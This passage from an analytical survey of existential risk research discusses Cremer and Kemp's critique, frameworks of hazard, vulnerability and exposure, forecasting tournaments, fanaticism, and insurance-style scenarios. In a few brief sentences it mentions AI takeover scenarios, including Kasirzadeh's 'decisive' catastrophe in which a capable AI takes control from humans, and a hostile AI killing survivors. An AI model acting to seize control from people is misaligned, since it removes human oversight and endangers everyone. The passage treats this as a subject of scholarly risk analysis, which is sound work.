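Ord could reply that people should prefer whichever choice a later generation can reverse, which would favour temporarily banning a dangerous technology over releasing it. But even reversible choices do permanent harm. If a ban delays a medical treatment by 50 years, lifting the ban will not bring back the people who died waiting. Anyone who thinks the delay worthwhile has already weighed those deaths against the danger.

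Ord writes that if "we" steer humanity to safety, "we will have time to think". Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are, since a risk that seems acceptable to one person may not be acceptable to another. Their argument still allows a more modest version of Ord's plan. People can agree to prevent extinction now and discuss many questions about the distant future later, but they cannot postpone every choice between competing values until they are safe.

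### The line between existential and catastrophic

Bostrom's priorities depend on separating disasters that would permanently destroy humanity's potential from those that would not. He thought philanthropists should not waste limited resources on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Ord is more moderate. He would spend something on reducing "risk factors", which are dangers that could make an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing one, but he still gives priority to direct risks.

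Cremer and Kemp say nobody knows enough to make this distinction. Economists struggle to forecast national income a year ahead, and demographers have often been wrong about population. A historian would have even less evidence for judging whether a particular famine or war would change humanity's course for thousands of years.

The distinction is still valid despite this objection, because a civilisation that recovers is different from one that never does, even if nobody can tell in advance which it will be. But the objection is a reason not to sort disasters into two categories before deciding where to spend money. If a war has a 10% chance of causing a permanent collapse, a planner should take that chance into account, whichever category the war is in.

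Cremer and Kemp would ask how much a process adds to the total chance of extinction, given the state of the world, and by what plausible routes, rather than whether it is an existential risk. Some writers have concluded that climate change is not an existential risk because its predicted effects would not kill everyone. But suppose the chance of extinction this century is 5%, and preventing severe climate change would reduce it to 4.5%, mainly by making wars less likely. Climate change then adds half a percentage point to the chance of extinction, even if heat and hunger alone could never kill everyone.

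Ord's idea of a risk factor can express the same thing, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. The new question also makes it harder to rank dangers. If a war would happen only with both severe climate change and a new kind of weapon, preventing either would prevent the war, so each contributes the full risk of the war. A researcher who adds the two contributions counts the same war twice.

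### The search for one fatal hazard

Cremer and Kemp write that researchers who look for a single hazard capable of killing everyone "will end up writing science fiction". They think the search favours speculative dangers such as AI over well-studied ones such as climate change, because climate data limit what anyone can plausibly claim. A complete route to extinction is easier to imagine and harder to rule out when it involves a machine that nobody has built.

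Ord conceded some of this in 2020, when he called the case for existential risk from AI "clearly speculative" and the most speculative case for any major risk in his book. That is a reason to doubt an estimate of the risk, but it does not show that the risk is small. Researchers have learned a great deal about AI since Cremer and Kemp wrote in 2021, and a critic now needs to examine that evidence instead of relying on how little there was then.

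In their introduction to the anthology, Beard and Hobson trace the appeal of focusing on a single hazard to the ancient story of a great flood, in which a single disaster strikes the world and one man survives because he was warned. They see the same pattern in stories about a hastily built AI that kills everyone, or about a few people who live through a nuclear winter in a bunker. A slow disaster with many causes makes a worse story, so it gets less attention. Bostrom gave a similar warning about films, which suggests that the field's founders saw the problem even if they did not avoid it.

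Expected-value reasoning gives researchers another reason to focus on speculative hazards. Cremer and Kemp illustrate this with Bostrom's "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. Even if Pascal thinks there is only one chance in a quadrillion that the stranger is telling the truth, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days in expectation, so he should apparently hand over the wallet. In the same way, a large enough future can make any story about extinction seem urgent. Cremer and Kemp report that researchers usually answer that advanced AI is not a tiny risk. If they are right, this answer defends work on AI, but it does not explain what to do about risks that really are tiny.

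They suggest ignoring risks below a certain probability, or risks inconsistent with what people already know about the world. A probability threshold would rule out the wizard, but it could also hide a larger danger. Researchers who ignored everything less likely than one in a million would ignore 100 separate dangers of one in two million each, which together add up to about one in 20,000. A plausibility test avoids this problem, but researchers would then have to agree on what is plausible.

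### Four parts of risk

Disaster researchers analyse risk in more detail, distinguishing the hazard (the harmful event) from vulnerability (the weakness it meets) and exposure (who or what is in its way). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, also considers the risks that come from people's responses. Cremer and Kemp complain that most books on existential risk discuss only a few selected hazards.

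They use solar geoengineering as an example. Governments could cool the Earth by spraying fine, sunlight-reflecting particles into the upper atmosphere. Considered only as a hazard, the spraying does not seem to threaten a global catastrophe. But it hides warming without removing the greenhouse gases that cause it. If a nuclear war, solar flare or volcanic eruption stopped the spraying for a long time, the hidden warming would return quickly, which researchers call a "termination shock". With all four parts filled in, the case might look like this.

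| Part of risk | What to ask | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What harmful event might happen? | A war stops the spraying, and the hidden warming returns within years |
| Vulnerability | Why would it do so much damage? | Farmers depend on the cooler climate, and no other country can take over the spraying |
| Exposure | Who is in its way? | Almost everyone, but above all people in places that are already very hot or short of food |
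| Response | What might people's reactions add? | Governments ban food exports or fight over who may restart the spraying |

The table shows several ways to reduce the risk, which an analysis of the spraying alone would miss. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a war that would stop the spraying for a decade. If only one country can spray, the chance of a termination shock is also 10%. If a second country keeps aircraft that would survive half of such wars, the chance falls to 5%, although war is no less likely. Governments could also use the spraying to offset less warming, which would make any shock smaller, or agree in advance to keep trading food.

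A fuller analysis requires more guesses, so it is not necessarily more accurate, although Cremer and Kemp expect it to be. If a result is the product of five numbers, each of which may be wrong by a factor of two, it could be wrong by a factor of 32. The analysis is most useful for finding weaknesses that people can repair, often without knowing the final probability.

It also doesn't settle whether governments should use solar geoengineering. Without the spraying, people would suffer from the warming it would have hidden. A chapter in Beard and Hobson doubts that anyone will ever be able to call the technology simply good or bad, because so much depends on the circumstances in which governments use it.

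The hardest step to explain is the one from catastrophe to extinction. If a termination shock and the wars that followed it killed 99.9% of the world's people, eight million would survive. An engineered virus or a hostile AI might kill them too, but it is less clear how failed harvests and broken supply chains would. A defender of the older approach can reasonably say that such an analysis explains how societies collapse but not how humanity ends. Cremer and Kemp could answer that eight million survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster than eight billion people are now, and studying hazards one at a time tends to miss this kind of link.

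### Other ways to study catastrophe

Some researchers had begun to look beyond hazards before *Democratising Risk* appeared. In "Governing Boring Apocalypses" (2018), Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas gave vulnerability and exposure as much attention as hazards. Their title refers to the possibility of humanity ending without a spectacular trigger. Beard and Hobson explain that studying all three often reveals more ways to reduce a risk. For example, a government may be unable to eliminate a dangerous virus, but it can move the laboratory that stores it out of a crowded city.

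The approach gives up the short list of dangers that made Bostrom's papers easy to use. Almost any weakness in a society might contribute to some disaster, so researchers need a further reason to choose which weaknesses to study. Cremer and Kemp also note that Liu, Lauta and Maas did not offer a new definition of existential risk.

Shahar Avin and colleagues, also in 2018, classified global catastrophes by which critical system is threatened, how the harm spreads around the world, and how efforts to prevent or limit it fail. Their scheme makes it easier to see what different disasters have in common. A huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war have different causes, but both could fill the sky with particles that block sunlight and ruin harvests. A government that stores food, or learns to produce it without much sunlight, is better prepared for both.

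A planner who used only this scheme would not know whether the eruption or the war was more likely, so the scheme can supplement estimates such as Ord's but not replace them. Cremer and Kemp object instead that neither 2018 framework considers the dangers that people's responses create.

Later researchers applied similar ideas to particular dangers. Ord discusses supervolcanoes because of the size of their eruptions. Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole instead compared the locations of active volcanoes with those of important factories and transport routes. They found that damage depends on an eruption's location as well as its size, since a fairly small one in the wrong place could disrupt trade around the world. This finding can help a company decide where to build a second factory, but it is much less useful for assessing the risk of extinction, because people can survive a long interruption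 of trade.

Beard and Hobson describe a study that reviewed published research to diagram how climate change might cause food shortages and then the collapse of societies. Such a diagram can show a vicious circle in which a bad harvest raises food prices, high prices lead to riots, and riots keep farmers from planting. Bostrom's list of separate hazards cannot represent a process like this. But an arrow shows only that one thing affects another. A reader also needs to know how large each effect is to judge whether the circle would stop at a few riots or bring down a government.

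The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction in "Two Types of AI Existential Risk". In a "decisive" catastrophe, a highly capable AI causes disaster abruptly, for example by taking control from humans. In an "accumulative" one, smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

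Her second category connects existential risk with problems that people already have, which many critics accuse the field of neglecting. It also changes which precautions matter. A company might test each model carefully before releasing it and still add to an accumulative risk, because no single model does much damage. But it is hard to know which harms will accumulate. Societies often repair damage, by passing laws or learning to distrust a new kind of fraud, so a long list of present harms is not enough to show that a collapse is coming. Attending to accumulation would also be a poor substitute for controlling a machine that could cause a disaster on its own.

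### Before and after publication

In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer wrote that by 2021 she found it "rather exhausting" to disagree with some of the core assumptions of effective altruists. By her account, she and Kemp thought that much of the field's method "made no sense", and they hoped that criticism would give other approaches more room. Many people had read a draft of their paper before its release in December 2021, as it thanks almost two dozen reviewers.

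What happened before its release is disputed. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where members of the movement discuss their work, says several senior figures in the field tried to stop publication. It also quotes a statement that Cremer and Kemp lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" because of the paper. These are serious allegations, but the post reports them second-hand. A senior reader who threatens authors' careers over an unwelcome paper is suppressing it, but one who advises against publishing a paper because it seems weak is not. Telling the two apart requires evidence of what people said and why.

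The paper had readers outside the movement within a year. In September 2022, an article in the British political journal *Renewal* drew on Cremer and Kemp's work in discussing Labour for the Long Term, a group that wanted the Labour Party to adopt policies against long-term risks. Jones and Klemperer (2022) discussed the paper in the same journal a month later.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruism. Crary (2023) discusses the collapse in a critique of the movement. In January 2023, Cremer argued in an article that effective altruists had ignored the risks in how they ran their institutions. On 2 February, the podcast Critiques of EA (2023) released a conversation in which she and Kemp discussed *Democratising Risk* and ways to make the movement less centralised.

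Effective altruists responded to Cremer in different ways. In a forum discussion begun by Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, a commenter called JWS found some of her concerns "very legitimate" and hoped she would keep engaging with the movement, but objected to a few "potshots". *If EA community building could be net negative, what follows* recommended adopting her reforms. Another forum post, *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, argued against some of them.

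The bankruptcy strengthened Cremer and Kemp's concern about relying on a few very rich donors. It has no bearing on whether Ord's definition hides his values or whether researchers should study exposure as well as hazards. JWS noted that Cremer did not consider longtermism or utilitarianism the main driver of Bankman-Fried's conduct, so she did not present the collapse as a test of those ideas.

Kemp continued to work with others in the field. In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke et al., 2023), he and his co-authors used ParEvo, a method in which a group writes branching stories about the future, to imagine what might become of their own research community. "Conflict and rapprochement" was among the main themes of their analysis, and they concluded that the community needed ways to resolve conflicts.

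### The 2024 reprint

Beard and Hobson reprinted the critique in their anthology of work by researchers in and around Kemp's own centre. The reprint shows that colleagues at Cambridge considered the paper an important part of the field's literature, but not that the wider field had accepted its arguments.

The argument is essentially the same in both versions. Cremer and Kemp expanded their description of existential ethics to explicitly include how societies should be structured in the present. They replaced "an existential risk" in the 2021 text with "what the field currently calls an existential risk". They also moved into the main text a footnote suggesting that it may be easier to begin by identifying dystopias most people would reject than by agreeing on humanity's potential. This brings them a little closer to the answer they had offered on Ord's behalf. The other visible changes are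 minor corrections and the conversion of footnotes to endnotes.

A list of "highlights" replaces the abstract, and its wording is stronger. The abstract's warning that existing approaches "perhaps even run the risk of increasing harm" becomes a claim that existential risk studies "currently poses a high level of 'response risk'", meaning that researchers could recommend measures that do more harm than good. In the body of both versions, the charge is mainly against the techno-utopian approach, not the whole field.

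The reprint keeps the citation counts from May 2021 and the statement that there seems to be "no coherent alternative" to the techno-utopian approach. The next two chapters of the anthology are the 2018 papers by Avin and colleagues and by Liu, Lauta and Maas, which Beard and Hobson present as steps towards such an alternative.

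## Whether an unprecedented catastrophe can be given a probability

Few critics of existential risk research trust its numbers, but they disagree about whether anyone could produce better ones. Stirling would reserve probabilities for familiar dangers such as road accidents. Cremer and Kemp still want to know how much each process adds to the chance of extinction, and the answer would be a probability. Part of the dispute is about what a probability means for an event that has never happened.

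### Frequencies, models and beliefs

Frequentist probabilities are measured rates, while Bayesian probabilities, the kind Bostrom uses, are degrees of belief that people should revise as evidence comes in. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, accept both kinds and note that Bayesian probabilities dominate the study of existential risk.

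Past frequencies can be used to estimate the probability of an asteroid impact, though even for asteroids a short record can mislead. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that none will hit in a particular century. Someone with records from only such a century might think that none ever would. Gordon Woo, who studies catastrophe risk, suggests also counting near misses, such as asteroids that passed close to the Earth.

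Researchers can estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe by modelling it as a series of steps that people have observed. To estimate the chance that influenza research starts a pandemic, for example, they multiply the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that biosecurity then fails. The estimate is only as good as the frequencies or beliefs that go into it, even though the calculation looks objective. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used the same simple model as Ron Fouchier, but their results and his differed by a factor of more than ten million.

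A probability that expresses a belief depends partly on what the person believed before seeing any evidence. One person might start out thinking that a new technology has a one-in-ten chance of being deadly, and another that it has a one-in-10,000 chance. Both then learn something that is three times as likely if the technology is deadly as if it is safe. By Bayes' theorem, the first person should now believe that the chance is 25% and the second that it is 0.03%. Their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 800. Twenty independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would bring both above 99.9%, and in most sciences people can collect that much evidence. Researchers of extinction usually can't, so their conclusions depend heavily on their starting beliefs.

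Anyone can give extinction a probability in the Bayesian sense. The dispute is over whether that number carries information about the world or only about the person who chose it.

### Ten methods and how well researchers use them

Beard, Rowe and Fox collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. They also compared ten methods, some of which nobody had yet used for existential risk, and rated each on four criteria: rigour (how well it uses scarce evidence), uncertainty (how well it deals with what people don't know), accessibility (whether a small research group could use it) and utility (how much its results help policymakers). They call their ratings informal.

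| Method | What researchers do | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reason from general facts, such as humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Extend past records, or multiply a few steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Map the combinations of failures that lead to disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
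| Bayesian networks | Do the same, but let the failures influence one another | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | Rework models of climate, disease or asteroids | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Give one person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Average many people's judgements | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted surveys | Give more weight to people who judge well | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
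| Enhanced solicitation | Train experts, or have them compare reasons and revise | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Read the probability from the price of a bet | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The doomsday argument, which belongs in the first row, treats the present as a random moment in humanity's lifetime. A random moment has a 97.5% chance of falling before the last fortieth of that lifetime. Since humans have existed for about 200,000 years, this gives a 97.5% chance that humanity will last at least another 5,100 years. Another version gives a 20% chance that humanity will not survive the next century. Neither version uses facts about weapons or viruses, but Beard and colleagues think such arguments might still help people choose a starting belief.

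Extrapolation at least begins with data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a regular curve, and extended the curve to human extinction. This gave a three-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal doesn't believe this estimate, because the data covered death tolls across three orders of magnitude and the extension covered another seven. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate 1,000 times smaller, and new weapons could make it much larger.

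In the review, 45% of the sources, including every one on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion rather than on data. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how sure they should be, but few of the people giving estimates mentioned having had any. Ord's table, which the review does not include, is one of the more careful individual judgements, because he explains his reasons and gives a margin of error.

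Averaging opinions reduces some errors, but the result can depend on whether the opinions are combined before or after the probabilities are multiplied. Three experts might put the chance of superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 10%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying each expert's two answers gives extinction estimates of 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. A journalist who instead multiplied the median answers to the two questions, both 50%, would report 25%.

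Beard and colleagues want researchers to make more use of enhanced solicitation, especially the Delphi technique, in which experts see one another's anonymous reasons and then revise their answers. They also describe interviews in which David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that would kill a billion people. The specialists tended to deny that this could happen. Manheim pointed to other kinds of natural catastrophe, challenged them to say why disease was different, and had them work out what such a disease would be like. After this, only one still insisted that it was impossible.

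Beard and colleagues count this as a success, and they may be right, since the specialists had given no good reason for their certainty. But Manheim had given them an argument and a scenario but no new data about disease. He had moved a story from "impossible" to "very unlikely", the step that worries Schuster and Woods.

The review's most damaging finding is that researchers in the field often repeat figures from poor uses of a method when better estimates exist. For instance, Robert Decker's estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt is popular in the field, although it is higher than most others and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic. Beard and colleagues blame much of the bad practice on researchers' concern for their reputations, since admitting uncertainty makes them seem less credible and setting out every step gives critics something to attack. The finding supports the critics'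 complaint about how the field uses numbers, but it also implies that the field could do better without giving numbers up.

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), replied in a 2020 paper, which he summarised in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He pointed out that the probability depends on how severe an event must be to count. If nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening, and one such war in five would end civilisation but only one in 1,000 would end humanity, the existential risk is 1% if the threshold is the end of civilisation and 0.005% if it is human extinction. He also noticed that, in the ratings, the methods that give the best results are the hardest to use.

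Baum then asked when anyone needs a probability estimate. A measure that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking however large or small the risk is. People in power often decide without an estimate, and when they do commission one, they may learn more from the analysis than from the final figure. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use but maintained that the field could easily improve on both.

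### The persuasion tournament

The largest attempt to improve on individual guesses drew on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. His Good Judgment Project had asked more than 2,000 people to forecast world events and found that some, whom he called superforecasters, consistently did better than the rest and outperformed intelligence professionals. Their accuracy fell considerably for events more than 12 months away.

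In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works with the economist Ezra Karger, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, who wrote about it with the Institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their answers. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000.

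| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Because nobody can pay a prize in 2100 for a correct forecast of extinction, the organisers rewarded participants on the distant questions for predicting what other participants would say. Superforecasters were better at this, and within both groups the people who did it best tended to give lower estimates of risk. But the superforecasters' lead came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

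The organisers also paid people to be persuasive, but *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found this easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they can't be proved wrong until much later, than if participants were carefully weighing faint clues about the future. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

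Some participants gave simpler explanations in the comments on the announcement. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject in the meantime. Another doubted that written comments were a good way to change minds about something so complicated. A reader also pointed out that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters had dropped out. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, so the 6% is not the view of experts in general.

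*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for closer discussion. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would reduce their disagreement. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

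How the question is asked may matter more than who answers it. The Institute surveyed college graduates, who gave a median chance of 5% for extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to one in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since experts had mostly thought about the subject beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the two groups' estimates on AI differ only by a factor of eight, so even a much weaker effect could exceed that difference.

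Baum's question about decisions can be applied to a programme that would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the programme would save about 300,000 lives in expectation on the superforecasters' estimate of the risk and 2.4 million on the experts'. If the same money could save 100,000 lives in some other way, both groups should still choose the programme. Their disagreement would matter if the alternative could save a million, because the superforecasters should then choose the alternative and the experts the programme. In the surveys that accompanied the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, despite disagreeing so much about the size of the risk from AI.

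### What three years can reveal about a century

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The percentages below are the probabilities each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

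| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

By contrast, they overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of existing trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

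The experts were less wrong about AI progress, but that does not show they were right about AI risk, because how fast AI improves is a different question from whether it will kill everyone. After the tournament, the superforecasters who answered a further survey gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. When told to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, they raised it to 1%. The experts' median was 2% without that assumption and 6% with it. On these figures, a superforecaster who became certain that such AI was coming would still be less worried than an expert who was not certain, so most of their disagreement is about what would happen after it arrived.

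The Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the most accurate forecasters did not share a view of that risk that others could adopt.

Waiting until 2100 would do little to show which group was nearer the truth. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving until then and the experts gave it 94%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.05 to one. Extinction would be stronger evidence, but nobody would be left to assess it. For the same reason, assuming that nothing will change is a poor guide to extinction risk, because it would be correct every time until extinction happened.

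Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) had named the two obstacles, slow feedback and the lack of good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes. The next group of questions will resolve in 2030 and may show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about the century. That would be some evidence, but it would still test their accuracy only over eight years.

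The forecasts still have some value. A median from people who wrote out their reasons is better than one famous person's guess, and the tournament showed where the forecasters disagree. But it did not show that anyone can distinguish a 0.4% risk of extinction from a 3% one.

### Multiplying a small chance by an enormous future

Someone could accept every probability in the field and still object to multiplying them by the number of people who might ever live. Cremer and Kemp's example was Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a vast reward persuades Pascal to give up his wallet. The same reasoning applies to a fundraiser for asteroid research, who could truthfully say that a donation has a minuscule chance of saving humanity. If the chance is one in a trillion and Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, the donation saves 10,000 lives in expectation. By this calculation, Pascal should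 prefer it to a charity that would certainly save a child.

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it ranks a gamble above a guaranteed benefit whenever the prize is big enough, however large the benefit and however small the chance of winning. Maximising expected value is fanatical if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

Most people find fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can be better than a certain smaller good, absurd, but it is hard to avoid. A 99% chance of rescuing ten million people seems better than the certain rescue of one million. A chance 99% as large of rescuing 100 million seems better still. After 1,000 such steps the chance of success is about one in 23,000, and after 2,000 it is about one in 540 million. Someone who prefers the certain rescue to the final gamble has to say which step was not an improvement, or deny that a series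 of improvements adds up to an improvement. Putting an upper limit on value avoids fanaticism, but at some point it makes additional lives count for almost nothing.

The usual reply, which Cremer and Kemp reported, is that the risk from AI is not tiny. A risk of several per cent is larger than many that people insure against. Even the superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction would justify a great deal of effort for the sake of people already alive, without counting 10¹⁶ future lives.

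This is a good reply for a government but a less complete one for an individual, who may have little chance of reducing even a large risk. If 10,000 researchers together lower the risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by one in a million on average. One can answer that voters and people who pay for flood defences are in the same position, and nobody calls them fanatics. This answer works if there is good evidence that the joint effort will succeed.

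The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the multiplication for the sake of argument but objects to the numbers in it. He thinks calculations like Bostrom's contain three mistakes: confusing risk over the whole future with risk in the near future, ignoring the risk that remains after a successful intervention, and assuming that future people will be as numerous as their environment allows.

The confusion about time periods matters because Bostrom's reduction of "one millionth of one percentage point", which sounds trivial, may require an almost perfectly safe civilisation if it refers to the risk over the full billion years. A billion years contains ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving them all, humanity would need to keep the average risk down to about one in 540,000 per century.

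If the reduction applies only to this century, the risk in later centuries limits its value. If every century has equal value and a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to complete four more centuries (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, and so on). Removing all of this century's risk raises the total to five, because this century is then certain and the expected number after it is still four. With a 1% risk in every century, removing this century's risk raises the total from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, although the risk removed in the second is only a twentieth as large.

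On a pessimist's estimate, each percentage-point cut in risk is therefore worth less. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while cutting it from 1% to zero is worth a whole century. An essay on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog notes that many philosophers believe both that humanity faces high risks and that reducing them has astronomical value. On Thorstad's arithmetic, these two beliefs are in tension.

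A defender can hold both by arguing that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and one in a million in every later one, humanity can expect about a million more centuries if it survives this one, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 10,000 centuries. Bostrom expects such a fall, but the calculation then depends on a forecast that the risk will become 200,000 times smaller and stay that low, which no forecasting tournament can check. The defender might add that even a 1% chance of the forecast being right would make the percentage point worth 100 centuries. That is true, but it returns to multiplying a small probability by a very large benefit, which risk estimates of several per cent were supposed to make unnecessary.

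Thorstad's corrections weaken the case for protecting people now alive much less, because a century of human life is several billion lives. Under the corrections, the claim that existential risk must outrank everything else by many orders of magnitude fails unless one also accepts the forecast of lasting safety.

### Stories for underwriters

Scenario writers and people who calculate risks often work separately, and some recent proposals try to combine their work. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from the view that the main difficulty with advanced AI is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong, a condition Stirling calls ignorance. They also describe a "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future dangers only from past ones.

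Their model is an exercise for American insurers. A law on terrorism insurance requires companies to estimate their losses from attacks that have never taken place. In one scenario, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters radioactive caesium, with the wind blowing from the south-west. The companies work out what they would owe for damaged buildings, lost business and injured workers.

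Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write detailed scenarios of this kind for AI. Groups of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would then estimate how likely each scenario was and what it would cost. Decision-makers would receive a summary, and the process would begin again. The writers and underwriters should stay independent so that nobody assesses a scenario they wrote.

The mathematics comes from insurance. If N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t and Zᵢ is the loss from the i-th disaster, the total loss is X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t). In the simplest version, the expected loss per year is the average number of disasters per year multiplied by the average loss from each. An analyst who has seen one $1 billion accident every ten years would expect losses of $100 million a year. If the analyst adds an imagined disaster that would cost $1 trillion and has a one-in-1,000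 chance of happening each year, the expected loss rises to $1.1 billion a year.

The proposal answers part of the literary critics' complaint. Bostrom ranked his scenarios alone and gave no probabilities. Under the proposal, a scenario would have to include causes and possible countermeasures in enough detail for someone else to find the weak step, which its proponents expect to reduce some fears and raise others. But each added detail makes a story less probable, while often making it more convincing. Keeping the underwriters separate from the writers helps only if the underwriters are better at resisting this effect.

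Insurers' estimates would still depend on judgement. The Atlanta exercise assumes the bomb has already gone off, so insurers need only estimate the losses, which they can do from the value of buildings and wages. The probability of an AI disaster is much harder to estimate, and no claims will come in to correct a bad estimate. Nobody knows how many dangers remain unimagined after the first thousand scenarios, and the paper acknowledges that deep ambiguity would remain.

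Extinction fits the proposal especially badly because it has no market price and would leave no insurer to pay. Underwriters also could not settle whether a permanent technological plateau is a loss at all. The proposal is better suited to disasters that people survive, where the analysis can be useful even if the probability is wrong. If a city learns from the Atlanta scenario that its hospitals could not treat so many radiation victims, it can start preparing the hospitals without knowing how likely the bomb is.

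## What follows from unpredictability

Most measures against extinction are harder to judge than preparing a city's hospitals for a radioactive bomb. Critics who say that existential risk research infers too much from the unpredictability of the future may be making either of two charges. The first is that researchers believe in dangers merely because nobody can rule them out. The second is that their remedies need foresight that the researchers themselves say nobody has. Someone could make one of these mistakes without the other, since a scientist with excellent evidence of a danger may have no idea how to reduce it, and a person who fears an imaginary danger may propose a harmless remedy.

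### From a possibility to a presumed fact

*If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) described how a mere possibility can come to be treated as fact in writing about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, and about plans to use it to enhance human beings. A writer begins with an "if", a technology that might exist one day, and moves on to a "then", a consequence that demands attention now. By that point, the writer no longer treats the technology as only a possibility. Nordmann called this "foreshortening of the conditional".

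One of his examples is immortality. If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research will bring immortality within a relevant period is already complicit in murder.

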